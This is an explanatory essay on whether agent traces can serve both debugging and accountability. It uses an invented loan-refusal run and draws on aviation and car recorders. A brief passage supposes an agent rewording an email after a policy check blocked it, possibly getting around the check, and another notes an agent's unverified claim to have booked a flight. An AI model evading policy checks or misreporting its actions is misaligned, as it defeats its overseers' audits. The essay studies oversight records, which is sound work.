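# Can One Trace Serve Both Debugging and Accountability for Autonomous Agents?

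## What an agent trace is and the two jobs asked of it

A software agent is a language model, together with surrounding code, that works on a task over several steps by calling tools. The model itself only produces text, so to open a file or send an email, it writes a request that the code carries out. The code then adds the result to the text the model reads next, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a set limit. Companies use agents to write software, trade shares and answer customers.

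An agent trace is a step-by-step record of one agent run. Engineers collect traces to find out why an agent failed. An auditor, a regulator or a customer with a complaint may want to use the same record for accountability.

### The agent and its harness

Engineers call the surrounding code the *harness*. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. According to the same study, the phrase "harness engineering" came into use only in February 2026, though engineers were already building harnesses, often under the name "scaffold". For example, *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation for Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

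The harness is the most important part of an agent for record-keeping because it assembles the prompts, runs the tools and manages any memory, and can log each operation as it happens. The model's own account is a weaker source. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent's last message reads "Your flight has been booked", but someone would have to check the database to know whether the reservation exists. A 2026 guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) similarly advises engineers to summarize a run from its trace rather than rely on the model's description of what it did.

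### Spans and traces

A trace consists of *spans*. A span records one timed operation, such as a model call or a tool call. It contains a name, a start time, an end time and attributes, which are labelled values such as the tool's name. It also contains its own identifier, its parent span's identifier and the trace's identifier.

A *trace* is the linked spans of one run. *Traces*, a guide from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many tracing tools share, gives a toy example. A span named "hello" has no parent, which makes it the root. Two other spans, one for greetings and one for salutations, contain the identifier of "hello" in their parent field, and all three share a trace identifier. Software can rebuild the tree from those fields alone. In an agent's trace, the root span covers the whole run, and the model calls, tool calls and any helper agents are below it in the tree.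 OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has begun to standardize their names.

A team can trace every run without *content capture*, which means storing the text of prompts, answers and tool results. With content capture off, an engineer gets timings, names and sizes. People use "trace" for both kinds of record, which causes some confusion. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts instructions, retrieved documents and messages between agents as parts of an agent trace.

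### Where tracing came from

Tracing is older than agents. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described a system that Google had by then run for over two years, and which built on the research systems Pinpoint, Magpie and X-Trace. A single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each with its own team, so an engineer could see that searches were slow without knowing which service was at fault. Dapper gave each traced request an identifier and passed that identifier from machine to machine, so that engineers could join up the records afterwards.

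Tracing every request with Dapper lengthened the average response time on one Google web-search cluster by 16.3%, while tracing one request in 1,024 caused no measurable slowdown. Dapper's first production version therefore kept about one trace in 1,024. Keeping only some traces to reduce overhead is called *sampling*. Google lost little information this way, because on such a busy service a notable pattern that appears once "will surface thousands of times". OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* says that in today's high-volume systems, 1% of traces or fewer can accurately represent the rest. Head sampling selects traces at the start of a run, usually from the trace identifier. Tail sampling waits until the run is over, so it can keep, for example, every trace that contains an error.

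Short retention has a similar logic. Even after sampling, Dapper produced more than a terabyte a day, and its users wanted to keep at least two weeks of it, which Google had to weigh against the price of disks. Two weeks is still a common figure. LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* gives 14 days as the default in LangSmith, the company's service for storing agent traces, and 400 days for traces that a customer upgrades. Nobody can restore the traces after deletion. Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* lists 15 or 30 days for the indexed spans in its monitoring service. This is usually fine for debugging, because a trace of a slow search is not much use once the team has replaced the code that ran it.

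Some stores also let users edit stored traces. LangChain's *Update a run* documents a command that changes chosen fields of a stored run. This helps when a program logs a call at its start and fills in the result later. Langfuse, a rival product, instead treats stored traces as immutable in its version 4, so re-sending a record creates a duplicate and leaves the original in place.

### Repairing a system and judging an action

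In debugging, an engineer finds a fault, changes the system to repair it, and checks that the fault is gone. Accountability is the ability to reach a defensible judgment about whether an action complied with a rule and who must answer for it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability from *auditability*, which means that a system leaves enough trustworthy evidence for such a judgment, and sets five conditions for auditability.

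Their running example is a company's agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Suppose a policy check had blocked the first version of the email, the agent had reworded it and tried again, and a person had approved the second attempt. An auditor who can see only the records query and the sent email cannot tell whether the agent complied with the policy or got around it. According to Nian and colleagues, traces often omit retries, approvals and handoffs between agents.

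Debugging can also tolerate more error than accountability can. An engineer can guess, because a wrong guess wastes only an afternoon and the next test will expose it. An auditor cannot settle the matter by rerunning the agent, because the same input can produce a different sequence of tool calls, as AAIF points out. The auditor's finding also has to survive a challenge from whoever it goes against.

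### A refused loan

The table follows one loan application through an invented lender's agent, which processes 10,000 applications a day. The lender refuses this applicant. All the data is made up, and the table omits the shorter model calls between steps. In OpenTelemetry, a span that finishes without an error keeps the default status, "Unset".

**Invented example: one run of the lender's agent (times in seconds)**

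| Event | Start | Duration | What happens | Span status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 73.4 | The harness receives the application and starts the agent (root span, covering the whole run) | Unset |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | The agent reads the application form | Unset |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | Model call: the model requests a credit report | Unset |
| 4 | 3.9 | 10.0 | The harness queries the credit bureau; the query times out | Error |
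| 5 | 13.9 | 1.2 | The harness retries the query; the bureau returns a report | Unset |
| 6 | 16.9 | 6.8 | The agent delegates the income check to a second agent | Unset |
| 7 | 17.2 | 6.3 | The second agent reads bank statements and returns a monthly income | Unset |
| 8 | 25.2 | 0.4 | The agent fetches the lending policy from a document store | Unset |
| 9 | 25.6 | 4.6 | Model call: the model compares the file with the policy and proposes a refusal | Unset |
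| 10 | 30.2 | 41.0 | The harness shows the proposal to a loan officer and waits | Unset |
| 11 | 71.2 | 0.1 | The loan officer's approval arrives | Unset |
| 12 | 72.9 | 0.5 | The agent sends the refusal letter | Unset |

An engineer looks first at events 4 and 5. The credit bureau failed to answer within ten seconds, the harness tried again, and the second query worked. Excluding the loan officer's 41 seconds, the run took 32.4 seconds, and the timeout accounts for nearly a third of that. If other traces have the same gap, the team might shorten the time limit or raise the problem with the bureau. Any run with a timeout would work as evidence, and the engineer doesn't need to know who the applicant was or whether she got the loan.

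The applicant wants to know why she was refused, which event 9 should record, and who approved the refusal, which events 10 and 11 should record. With content capture off, event 9 shows a model call that lasted 4.6 seconds but not the reason for the refusal. Event 11 may not help her much either. AAIF's list of what to track from the first day includes the approval status of a tool call, but that status doesn't identify who approved it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that trade securities, calls for recording who approved, overrode or escalated an order, and why.

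The engineer sees the 41 seconds as waiting time, but they give the applicant reason to ask whether the officer opened her file. The retry, though technically harmless, may have left two inquiries on her credit record.

Suppose the document store returned last year's lending policy at event 8, and she qualifies under the current one. The status column would stay the same, because it shows only whether each operation finished without an error, and a wrongful refusal doesn't cause one.

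Her trace may also no longer exist. OpenTelemetry suggests that a team may not want to sample at "tens of small traces per second", and ten thousand runs a day is only about 0.12 a second. Bare spans need little storage at this volume: at Dapper's average of 426 bytes, the twelve spans in the table, multiplied by 10,000 runs, come to about 51 megabytes a day. Text takes far more, since a single agent run can involve hundreds of thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), so a lender that captures it all may be tempted to sample. At a rate of 1%, it would keep 100 runs a day, with a 99% chance of discarding this applicant's. A tail-sampling rule that keeps every trace with an error would save hers because of the timeout, but it could drop an identical refusal in which the bureau answered promptly.

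If the trace survives sampling, a 14-day retention default would delete it before many applicants had found someone to complain to. If the store permits edits, an employee of the lender could change event 11 after the complaint arrived. Nian and colleagues point out more generally that database tables that anyone with access can modify are convenient to operate but weak as evidence.

Still, the engineer and the applicant are asking about the same twelve events, and recording them twice would need a reason. The stale policy matters to both of them, since he would fix the document store and she would want her application reconsidered. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build harnesses, assigns one set of execution records to debugging, compliance auditing and incident analysis. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) also starts from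 engineering records but adds to them: an explicit log of decisions, storage where entries can be added but not changed, and separate views for auditors.

Ren and colleagues are more skeptical. They write that research on observing agents "was built for engineers who operate agents" and that independent reviewers need something else from it. They propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including its inputs, the tool calls, the output and any human intervention. None of the trading-agent studies they surveyed recorded everything needed to do this.

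Can the lender keep one record of each run that lets its engineers fix the agent and also lets an outsider with no reason to trust the lender establish why this applicant was refused and who must answer for it?

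## Listing the questions the record must answer

What a record must contain depends heavily on who reads it and what they want to find out. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a model of accountability from the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, in which an actor gives an account of its conduct to a forum that can discuss the account and impose consequences. Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum: elected representatives, courts, auditors and regulators, professional peers, and civil society together with individuals.

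Elected representatives rarely look at single loan files. The invented lender's remaining readers are a court, a regulator, the applicant and two people inside the company: the engineer who maintains the agent, and an investigator, such as a compliance officer looking into the applicant's complaint.

### Five readers of one refusal

Shah and Kathrotia (2026) say in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an operator must be able to establish afterwards why the agent took an action, which input caused it, and whether a recovery restored a safe state. For the refused loan, the engineer would ask why the model proposed a refusal, whether last year's lending policy caused it, and whether the retried credit query had any lasting effects. The record's other readers share some of these questions and add their own.

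**Invented example: who needs an answer to which question about the refused loan**

| Question | Engineer | Investigator | Regulator | Court | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which operations failed or ran slowly? | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Which lending policy did the agent apply? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On what grounds did it propose a refusal? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
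| Has the same error affected other applicants? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Who approved the refusal, and with what authority? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could anyone have altered the record? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the lender take reasonable care in setting the agent up? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

All five need the content of events 8 and 9, the policy lookup and the proposed refusal, which is the best argument for a single record. The readers differ in whether they need to know who was involved and whether they can trust that nobody edited the trace. An engineer, for example, doesn't need to know who the loan officer was and has no reason to suspect colleagues of editing the trace.

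Two readers can also ask a question in the same words but need different evidence. An engineer checking that the approval step works needs only a yes or no to "Did a person approve this?", while a regulator asking it may want to know whether that person could have stopped the refusal. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a record can settle a legal question of fact like the regulator's only if it maps the recorded events to the legal category at issue and includes the relation between events on which the answer depends, such as who held authority over what, and when.

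In the loan run, the officer could intervene only if they had the power to reject the proposal and enough time to use it. Event 10 includes a 41-second wait, but not whether a "reject" button existed or whether the letter would have gone out anyway after a minute. Similarly, the approval was valid only if the lender had authorized this officer to approve refusals and had not withdrawn that authority by event 11. A log with just an approval and a timestamp doesn't include this information about the officer's authority.

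Janssen claims only that these two things are necessary. A record with both can still be false or incomplete. He also leaves out fairness and non-discrimination because they are properties of many decisions together, so a regulator who suspects the lender of discriminating needs far more than this applicant's trace. He plans to give the same cases to three expert panels. The first would get a plain action log, the second would also get information about where the data came from, and the third would get all of this plus the legal categories. He has not reported results, and he concedes that the criterion would be trivial if deployed records already met it.

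### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues work out what the record must contain from the verdict an auditor has to deliver. That verdict has five parts: an action, the context in which it happened, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is. Each part requires its own condition, and they propose two measures for each.

| Part of the verdict | Condition | Measures |
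|---|---|---|
| Action | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; share of the needed fields that survive for each |
| Context | Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases that the record covers; total length of the missing ones |
| Compliance | Policy checkability | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record; delay between a violation and the point where the record reveals it |
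| Responsibility | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of the chain recovered |
| Integrity | Evidence integrity | Strength of protection, from none to digital signatures; time needed to verify it |

The paired measures detect different failures. If the lender counts eight of the loan run's twelve events as relevant to its rules, and all eight appear in the trace, coverage of actions is 100%. But if reconstructing an action takes five fields (the tool's name, the time, the caller, the arguments and the result) and content capture is off, the last two are missing, and the trace holds only 60% of what an auditor needs about each action. Similarly, if the run has five phases and the trace omits only the officer's review, it covers 80% of the phases but misses 41 of the run's 73.4 seconds.

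Responsibility is a chain because the component that carries out an action often isn't the one that started it. At event 7, a second agent reads the applicant's bank statements. If the record doesn't link that step to the handoff at event 6, an investigator can't trace the income check past the second agent to learn who asked for it or with what instructions.

The conditions also depend on one another. An auditor can't check a rule against actions and phases that are absent from the record, and if someone could have edited the record unnoticed, no other part of the verdict can be trusted. Nian and colleagues argue that all five conditions are necessary because each can fail while the others hold, but they do not prove that five are enough or say how high each score should be. They also have not yet completed an audit of any deployed system. For now, the framework is most useful as a checklist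 of ways a record can fall short.

### One missing field

Suppose the lender requires a human to approve every refusal before it goes out. Software can check rules of this kind against a record, and Nian and colleagues allow three possible outcomes: comply, violate and undecidable.

To apply the rule, an auditor needs the time of the refusal, the officer's decision and the time of that decision. Let *F* be this set of required fields, and let *R* be the set of all fields the auditor can recover from the steps that bear on the rule, here events 10, 11 and 12. The rule is decidable only if *R* contains every field in *F*. If the harness logs the wait and the letter but has no approval field, the officer's decision is missing from *R*, so the rule is undecidable for this run.

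The auditor can't tell whether the lender complied. The record contains no approval, but the officer may well have clicked "approve" on a screen that the harness didn't log. Even if the lender kept every such trace for ten years, the auditor couldn't tell whether any of its refusals followed the rule. If three of the lender's ten rules depend on the approval field, an auditor can check compliance with at most seven from these traces.

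Nian and colleagues call this proposition "not a deep result", and it follows almost immediately from the meaning of "required". It is also a little too strong. If the letter had gone out at 25 seconds, before the harness showed the proposal to the officer at 30.2 seconds, an investigator could reasonably call that a violation without any approval field, provided the officer had no other way to approve it. So an investigator without the field can sometimes establish that a refusal broke the rule, though never that it complied.

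A missing approval is also ambiguous when the record does have a place for approvals. If event 11 is absent, perhaps nobody approved the refusal, or perhaps somebody did and the harness failed to log it. Nian and colleagues note that their coverage measure can't distinguish the two, and suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might. In the lender's case, the harness would write one entry when it asks for approval and another when the request closes, with "approved", "rejected" or "no answer", so a request that nobody approved would still have a closing entry.

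Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which researchers replayed existing agent logs through software that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without this information, the software could do little more than flag risky types of action, and it flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. The logs came from research benchmarks, which may have had no human to ask for approval, so companies' logs could be more complete.

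One company's experience suggests how a record can end up without the reviewer's identity. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a firm that set up Langfuse both to debug its AI features and to meet the logging duty in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act. The tool partly served both purposes, but it recorded only which customer organization used the system, not which person checked the result. The Act requires that person's identity for certain high-risk systems. Recording it would have required changing how users log in and raised privacy concerns.

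The approval field is easy to specify. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, under which audit logs should record the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. The same work points out that keeping a log and providing human oversight are separate legal duties. Even a perfect approval entry proves only that somebody clicked, not that they looked at the file.

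### When authority changes hands

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses this last problem. Current logs focus on system events such as inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that in high-risk work shared between people and AI, many serious failures instead happen because people are unclear about their roles, delegation goes wrong, or oversight formally exists but nobody exercises it. It calls the missing information the *interaction-trace gap* and argues that logs with this gap do not meet the requirements of Article 12.

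The proposed remedy is a minimum set of extra entries. They record when authority passes between person and system, the system's declared and observed roles, oversight checkpoints, attempts to repair a misunderstanding, signs that person and system were working from the same information, and who owned the final decision.

In the loan run, authority passes to the officer at event 10 and returns to the agent at event 11. If officers accept 998 of every 1,000 proposals the agent makes, it is hard to maintain that the agent only advises, even if the lender's documents describe it as an adviser. An entry showing that the officer opened the lending policy before approving would be a sign of shared information. Opening the policy would also have given the officer a chance to notice that it was last year's.

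The paper illustrates its schema with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. These examples make it plausible that the extra entries would matter in a dispute, but they don't test whether the entries help investigators reach better findings.

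Engineers have some use for these entries too. If officers approve nearly everything, the approval step is catching few errors, and an engineer who relies on it as a safeguard would want to know. But recording who owns the final decision doesn't help with debugging, so a team that records only what it needs for repairs will probably leave it out.

### Cause, law and blame

If the trace has every field described so far, an investigator can establish that the document store returned the old policy, that the model applied it correctly, and that the officer approved the result. These are causal findings, and Shah and Kathrotia warn that tracing a technical failure to its source is distinct from allocating legal or organizational responsibility. The law may hold the lender answerable whichever component failed, while moral blame depends on what people knew, what they controlled and what they could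 have foreseen.

Even the causal finding leaves several possible causes. Under a well-known legal test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The old policy meets this test because the refusal depended on it. The officer's approval also meets it, as does the decision, whoever made it, to let the document store serve old versions without a warning. No trace records that last decision.

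Is the officer to blame for approving after 41 seconds? An officer who works at that pace for an eight-hour shift gets through about 700 files. If the lender set that target, blaming the officer seems unfair. It seems less unfair if the officer had ten files that day and spent the afternoon elsewhere. If each trace identifies the officer, an investigator could use the traces to count that day's approvals. But the staffing plan, the officer's training and the manager's instructions are in other records, if anyone wrote them down.

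Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) therefore defines traceability more broadly than engineers usually do. It requires establishing how a system worked, as well as how and why people created it. Some older definitions are just as broad. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a technical report on software configuration that defines traceability as the degree to which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". But the same paper observes that nothing in the traced record shows whether an element has done so. A trace can link the refusal to a policy document without establishing that the policy was a good reason to refuse her.

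Cobbe and colleagues propose *reviewability*, which they derive from the way English courts review decisions by public bodies. A court looks at the whole process, from before the decision to its effects. Under this approach, the lender would keep records of how it commissioned, designed and tested the agent, as well as of individual decisions and later investigations. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often originate outside the model, in the purpose an organization uses it for or in mistaken assumptions about how people will work with it. Organizations often fail to record these things because no one expects them to matter.

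They also warn that an incomplete record can misdirect blame. In the loan trace, the officer is the only employee of the lender who appears, so anyone looking for a person to blame will find the officer first. The manager who set the target and the engineer who configured the document store don't appear. A more detailed trace of the same run would make this worse, because it would add evidence about the officer and none about the others.

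Too much information, or information in the wrong form, can obscure a process as effectively as secrecy, so recording and disclosing everything isn't a solution either. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that most people want to learn how models work, and think people care instead about what a decision process is for and what it does to them. The applicant would probably get more from a page that names the policy, the ground for refusal and the person who can reconsider the decision than from a trace of twelve spans. A sensible compromise is a trace that contains identifiers for the policy version, the agent's configuration and the instructions in force that day, so that an investigator can find the records the lender keeps elsewhere.

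### Can any rule divide the blame?

Shah and Kathrotia cite a result that would limit what even a complete set of records could do. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, model teams of people and AI agents who influence one another, and consider rules that divide responsibility for an outcome among the members. They set four requirements:

- A member bears responsibility only if its action made a difference to the outcome.
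- A member's share can't exceed the probability it could have given the outcome beforehand, based on what it knew and did.
- At least one member's share reaches a fixed minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

The conflict arises when the team contains a feedback loop with at least one person and one AI agent in it. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest such product among the agents in the loop. They argue that no member can predict the loop's joint outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop of *n* members, the shares can then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever

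Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and about 0.667 for a loop of three. With three members and Λ at 0.7, the shares add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. People outside the loop can't take it on, because their actions made no difference. Audits help only if they make the agent more predictable to its supervisor, which in this model counts as reducing the agent's autonomy.

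This result mostly doesn't apply to the lender's agent. Tibebu and Shemtaga exempt one-way review, in which a person checks the agent's output and the agent doesn't adapt to the response. If the officer's approval only releases the letter, there is no loop in their sense. If the officer could send the proposal back with comments and the agent revised it, the two would form a loop with a threshold of 0.5.

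The proof has a problem, however, because it derives the limit on prediction from how much a member's information reveals about the outcome and ignores how likely the outcome was to begin with. Suppose an officer and a highly autonomous agent work through cases together, and 90% end in refusal. An officer with no insight into the agent can still predict a refusal with probability 0.9, but with Λ at 0.9, the formula allows at most 0.1. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes the base rate, but the final limit omits it. The shares may therefore still add up to 1 for common outcomes.

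Rare outcomes cause the opposite problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that an acceptable rule always exists below the threshold, but their argument assumes that the members' predictive probabilities add up to at least 1. A loan officer who works alone with paper files might know that one refusal in fifty is wrong. For any particular wrongful refusal, the second requirement caps the officer's share at 2%, and nobody else can bear the remaining 98%. So the requirements conflict even when no AI is involved. Their tests on 3,000 randomly generated teams don't resolve this because, as they say themselves, the tests check only the model's internal consistency.

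So the result depends mainly on capping each person's share of blame by their foresight and requiring the shares to add up to 1. (The minimum share plays no part in the contradiction.) Courts often do neither. Under joint and several liability, which Tibebu and Shemtaga mention as a precedent for other approaches, each defendant can be liable for all of an indivisible harm. They also acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if responsibility can rest with the group as a whole. Their model lets software carry a share of the blame. If only people could carry it, a loop with one person would fail their requirements as soon as the agent had any autonomy, which suggests that the requirements are too strict to describe how organizations assign responsibility.

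Organizations usually assign responsibility by role. The lender can name a manager who answers for refusals, whether or not that manager worked on the file. Under Tibebu and Shemtaga's requirements, this is illegitimate if the manager's actions had no effect on the outcome, but it is ordinary practice in a bank. An investigator would then need the manager's name, the document that gave them the role, and, to judge the officer fairly, a copy of what the officer's screen showed during those 41 seconds.

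## Deciding who may use the record: lessons from aircraft, cars and robots

A copy of the officer's screen would help an investigator judge the officer fairly, but the officer may reasonably ask what else the lender would use it for. Pilots have had the same worry since microphones went into cockpits in the 1960s. Aviation regulators responded by setting different rules for each recorder, and car regulators later did much the same.

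### Three recorders in one aircraft

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) dates the flight data recorder to 1958, when larger aircraft began to carry one. Early models stored a few values, such as how the pilots moved the controls. Modern ones store more than 1,000, including the autopilot's settings, in a case that can survive a crash.

The *cockpit voice recorder* followed in 1966. Its microphone usually sits in the panel above the two pilots. It picks up their conversation, radio calls, engine noise, stall warnings and the sound of the landing gear, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026).

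The *quick access recorder* is for flights on which nothing went wrong. According to AviationPros' *More Protection?*, it can gather much more data than the flight data recorder. Airlines routinely download the data and, as AVweb explains, search it by computer for departures from standard procedures, so they can correct problems before they cause accidents. This is the closest aviation comes to debugging. An analyst who finds that many flights approach one runway too steeply can change the procedure without knowing who flew them.

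Pilots would have little reason to accept this monitoring if they could lose their licenses over any download. Under the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the agency will not use data from an approved monitoring program in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

The two data recorders store many of the same measurements, but the protection those measurements get depends on why they were collected. According to the *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, flight data has no special protection in an accident investigation, but other ICAO rules protect it in day-to-day operations.

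### Investigating without blame

ICAO's rules for accident investigation are in Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation. Under the annex, an investigation's only objective is to prevent accidents, and it must not apportion blame or liability. Courts and regulators can still do so, but in separate proceedings. ICAO adopted this rule because people who expect investigators' files to be used in a prosecution may refuse to talk to investigators.

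Standard 5.12 of the annex therefore restricts the use of records including cockpit recordings and their transcripts, witness statements taken by investigators, medical information, air traffic control recordings, and the investigators' own analysis. A country may release one of these for a purpose other than investigation only if an authority it has designated, often a court, finds that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. ICAO calls this the balancing test.

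Cockpit recordings are protected no matter who holds them. Most other records are protected only while investigators hold them, and anyone who wants one must go to the original source where possible. A prosecutor who can't get a mechanic's statement from the investigators' file, for example, can still interview the mechanic. Investigators must also publish a final report, within a year if possible. ICAO recommends that countries keep the report's analysis and conclusions out of liability cases, but leaves them free to let courts use the facts. The report gives victims' families an account of what happened even if they never hear the recording.

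Annex 13 bars the release of cockpit audio to the public, although a report can include relevant parts of the transcript. The US ban dates to a Delta Air Lines crash in 1988. Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) recounts that the crew joked about the flight attendants' dating habits shortly before takeoff, so that it would be on the recording if they crashed. The crew failed to set the wing flaps properly, and the plane crashed. The release of the audio embarrassed the pilots and the airline, and Congress then banned such releases.

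Flight data is not handled with such discretion. After a cargo plane crashed in Miami in September 2026, investigators took only days to release details from the flight data recorder that raised questions about the two pilots' actions (Rose, 2026, *Investigators release information from flight data recorder in Miami plane crash*).

The audio ban has also become harder to enforce. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, published spectrograms while investigating the crash of UPS flight 2976, which killed 15 people. Spectrograms are pictures of the frequencies in a sound. According to Michigan Public, one man with no knowledge of audio used AI tools to turn them back into cockpit sound in about ten minutes. The NTSB then temporarily took down its public files on every investigation. It had complied with the ban as it understood it, but hadn't realized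 how much of the protected recording was in the pictures.

Many countries have not put these protections into law. In October 2020, the worldwide implementation rate for laws against disclosing cockpit recordings was 48.91%, according to SKYbrary (2020), an aviation-safety reference site.

### The dispute over 25 hours

In July 2017, an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. Cockpit voice recorders at the time kept only the last two hours of sound. By the time Air Canada's officials learned how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the approach, and the NTSB had no direct evidence of what the crew had noticed or discussed.

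The NTSB asked for 25-hour recorders in 2018. It listed 14 events since 2003 in which a recorder had overwritten the relevant audio, and it had counted at least 14 more by January 2024. After the recorder on Alaska Airlines flight 1282 also lost its audio, the FAA issued guidance on preserving recordings (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*).

The FAA put the extra price of a 25-hour unit at no more than about $5,209, so cost was not much of an obstacle. The objections were mainly about privacy, which 37 commenters raised. Pilots' unions feared leaks. The Teamsters, whose members include pilots, warned that crews might censor themselves if employers could misinterpret their conversations, which could lead to mishaps. Others pointed out that a longer recording would capture earlier, unrelated flights and expose those crews to scrutiny. The Independent Pilots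 Association argued that some countries were already using recordings to treat accidents as crimes, contrary to Annex 13.

The FAA went ahead anyway. It replied that its regulations already forbid it from using these recordings to impose civil penalties or act against a pilot's certificate, and that it had no reports of its own staff misusing them. But it said that it has no control over a recording once the device goes back to the airline, and that pilots should raise such concerns with the operators. The reply is a good answer to worries about the regulator, but it does little for pilots who fear how their employer might use the recordings.

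The investigators have won longer cockpit recordings. Congress had already required 25-hour recorders in airliners built after May 16, 2025, and the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice from August 2026, gives May 16, 2030 as the deadline for refitting existing airliners. The requirement extends to smaller new aircraft in 2027 and 2029. The rule puts no new limits on what airlines may do with the recordings.

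### Two recorders in one car

Cars have a similar split. An *event data recorder* stores a few seconds of data around a crash. The US standard has set this at five seconds before the crash, and a rule adopted in 2024 lengthens it to 20. In 2020, UN Regulation No. 157 added a different device, the "data storage system for automated driving", for cars with automated lane-keeping. These cars drive themselves, but the driver must take over when prompted.

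| | Event data recorder | Data storage system for automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a record | A crash, which the car detects from a sudden change in speed or an airbag going off | Switching the system on or off, a request that the driver take over, an emergency maneuver |
| What it stores | Speed, braking, seat belts and airbags, several times a second | The type of event, with its date, time and reason |
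| What it helps to establish | How the car and its safety equipment behaved in the crash | Whether the driver or the system was in control |

One UN working group dealt with both devices but kept their requirements separate, because the police may need to know who was driving even when there was no crash. If a speed camera catches an automated car, for example, the event data recorder will have stored nothing.

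Privacy rules also differ. EU law requires event data recorders in new cars but forbids them to store the last four digits of the vehicle's identification number, and it lets authorities have the data only for accident research. A record of who was in control must identify the car to be useful. Germany's road traffic act, amended in 2017, lets traffic authorities demand this record and obliges the car's keeper to have it passed to people who need it for a claim after an accident.

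Software could produce both kinds of record from a single store, but someone would then have to enforce the difference at every request. A recorder that never stored the car's identity can't reveal it. (An investigator who pulls the recorder from a wreck knows whose car it was, of course, so this protects drivers in research databases better than it protects them in court.)

The US instead made event data the property of the car's owner or lessee, under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015. Anyone else needs consent, a court order or one of a few statutory exceptions, so an injured pedestrian may have to litigate to get the data. Car makers can also hold other data themselves, which became an issue in a 2025 Florida trial over a fatal Tesla crash.

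A tail-sampling rule that keeps only traces with errors has the same gap as an event data recorder. The useful model for the refused applicant is the UN's second device, which writes an entry whenever control changes hands, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In the loan run, control changes hands at events 10 and 11.

### The ethical black box

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" that would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and internal status. It was meant to establish how and why a robot had caused an accident, as a step toward determining who was responsible.

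*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) gives a fictional example in which a neighbor finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot, which should have called for help, wanders around the house. Without a recorder and a process for investigating, her family depends on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out whether the robot caused the fall and why it raised no alarm.

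The 2022 draft standard sets out three kinds of record. One describes the robot, including its maker and the name and contact details of a responsible person. Another describes the log, such as the dates of its oldest and newest entries. The third covers the robot's operation: commands to the motors and their actual positions, sensor readings, sound clips, camera images, text commands and replies, and a code for each decision with the reason for it. When the storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't affect the robot's behavior.

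Unlike the aviation rules, the draft gives one recorder several uses. Winfield and colleagues list accident investigation, debugging, and answering a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" They concede in a footnote that answering the user breaks the one-way rule, because the robot would have to read its own recorder.

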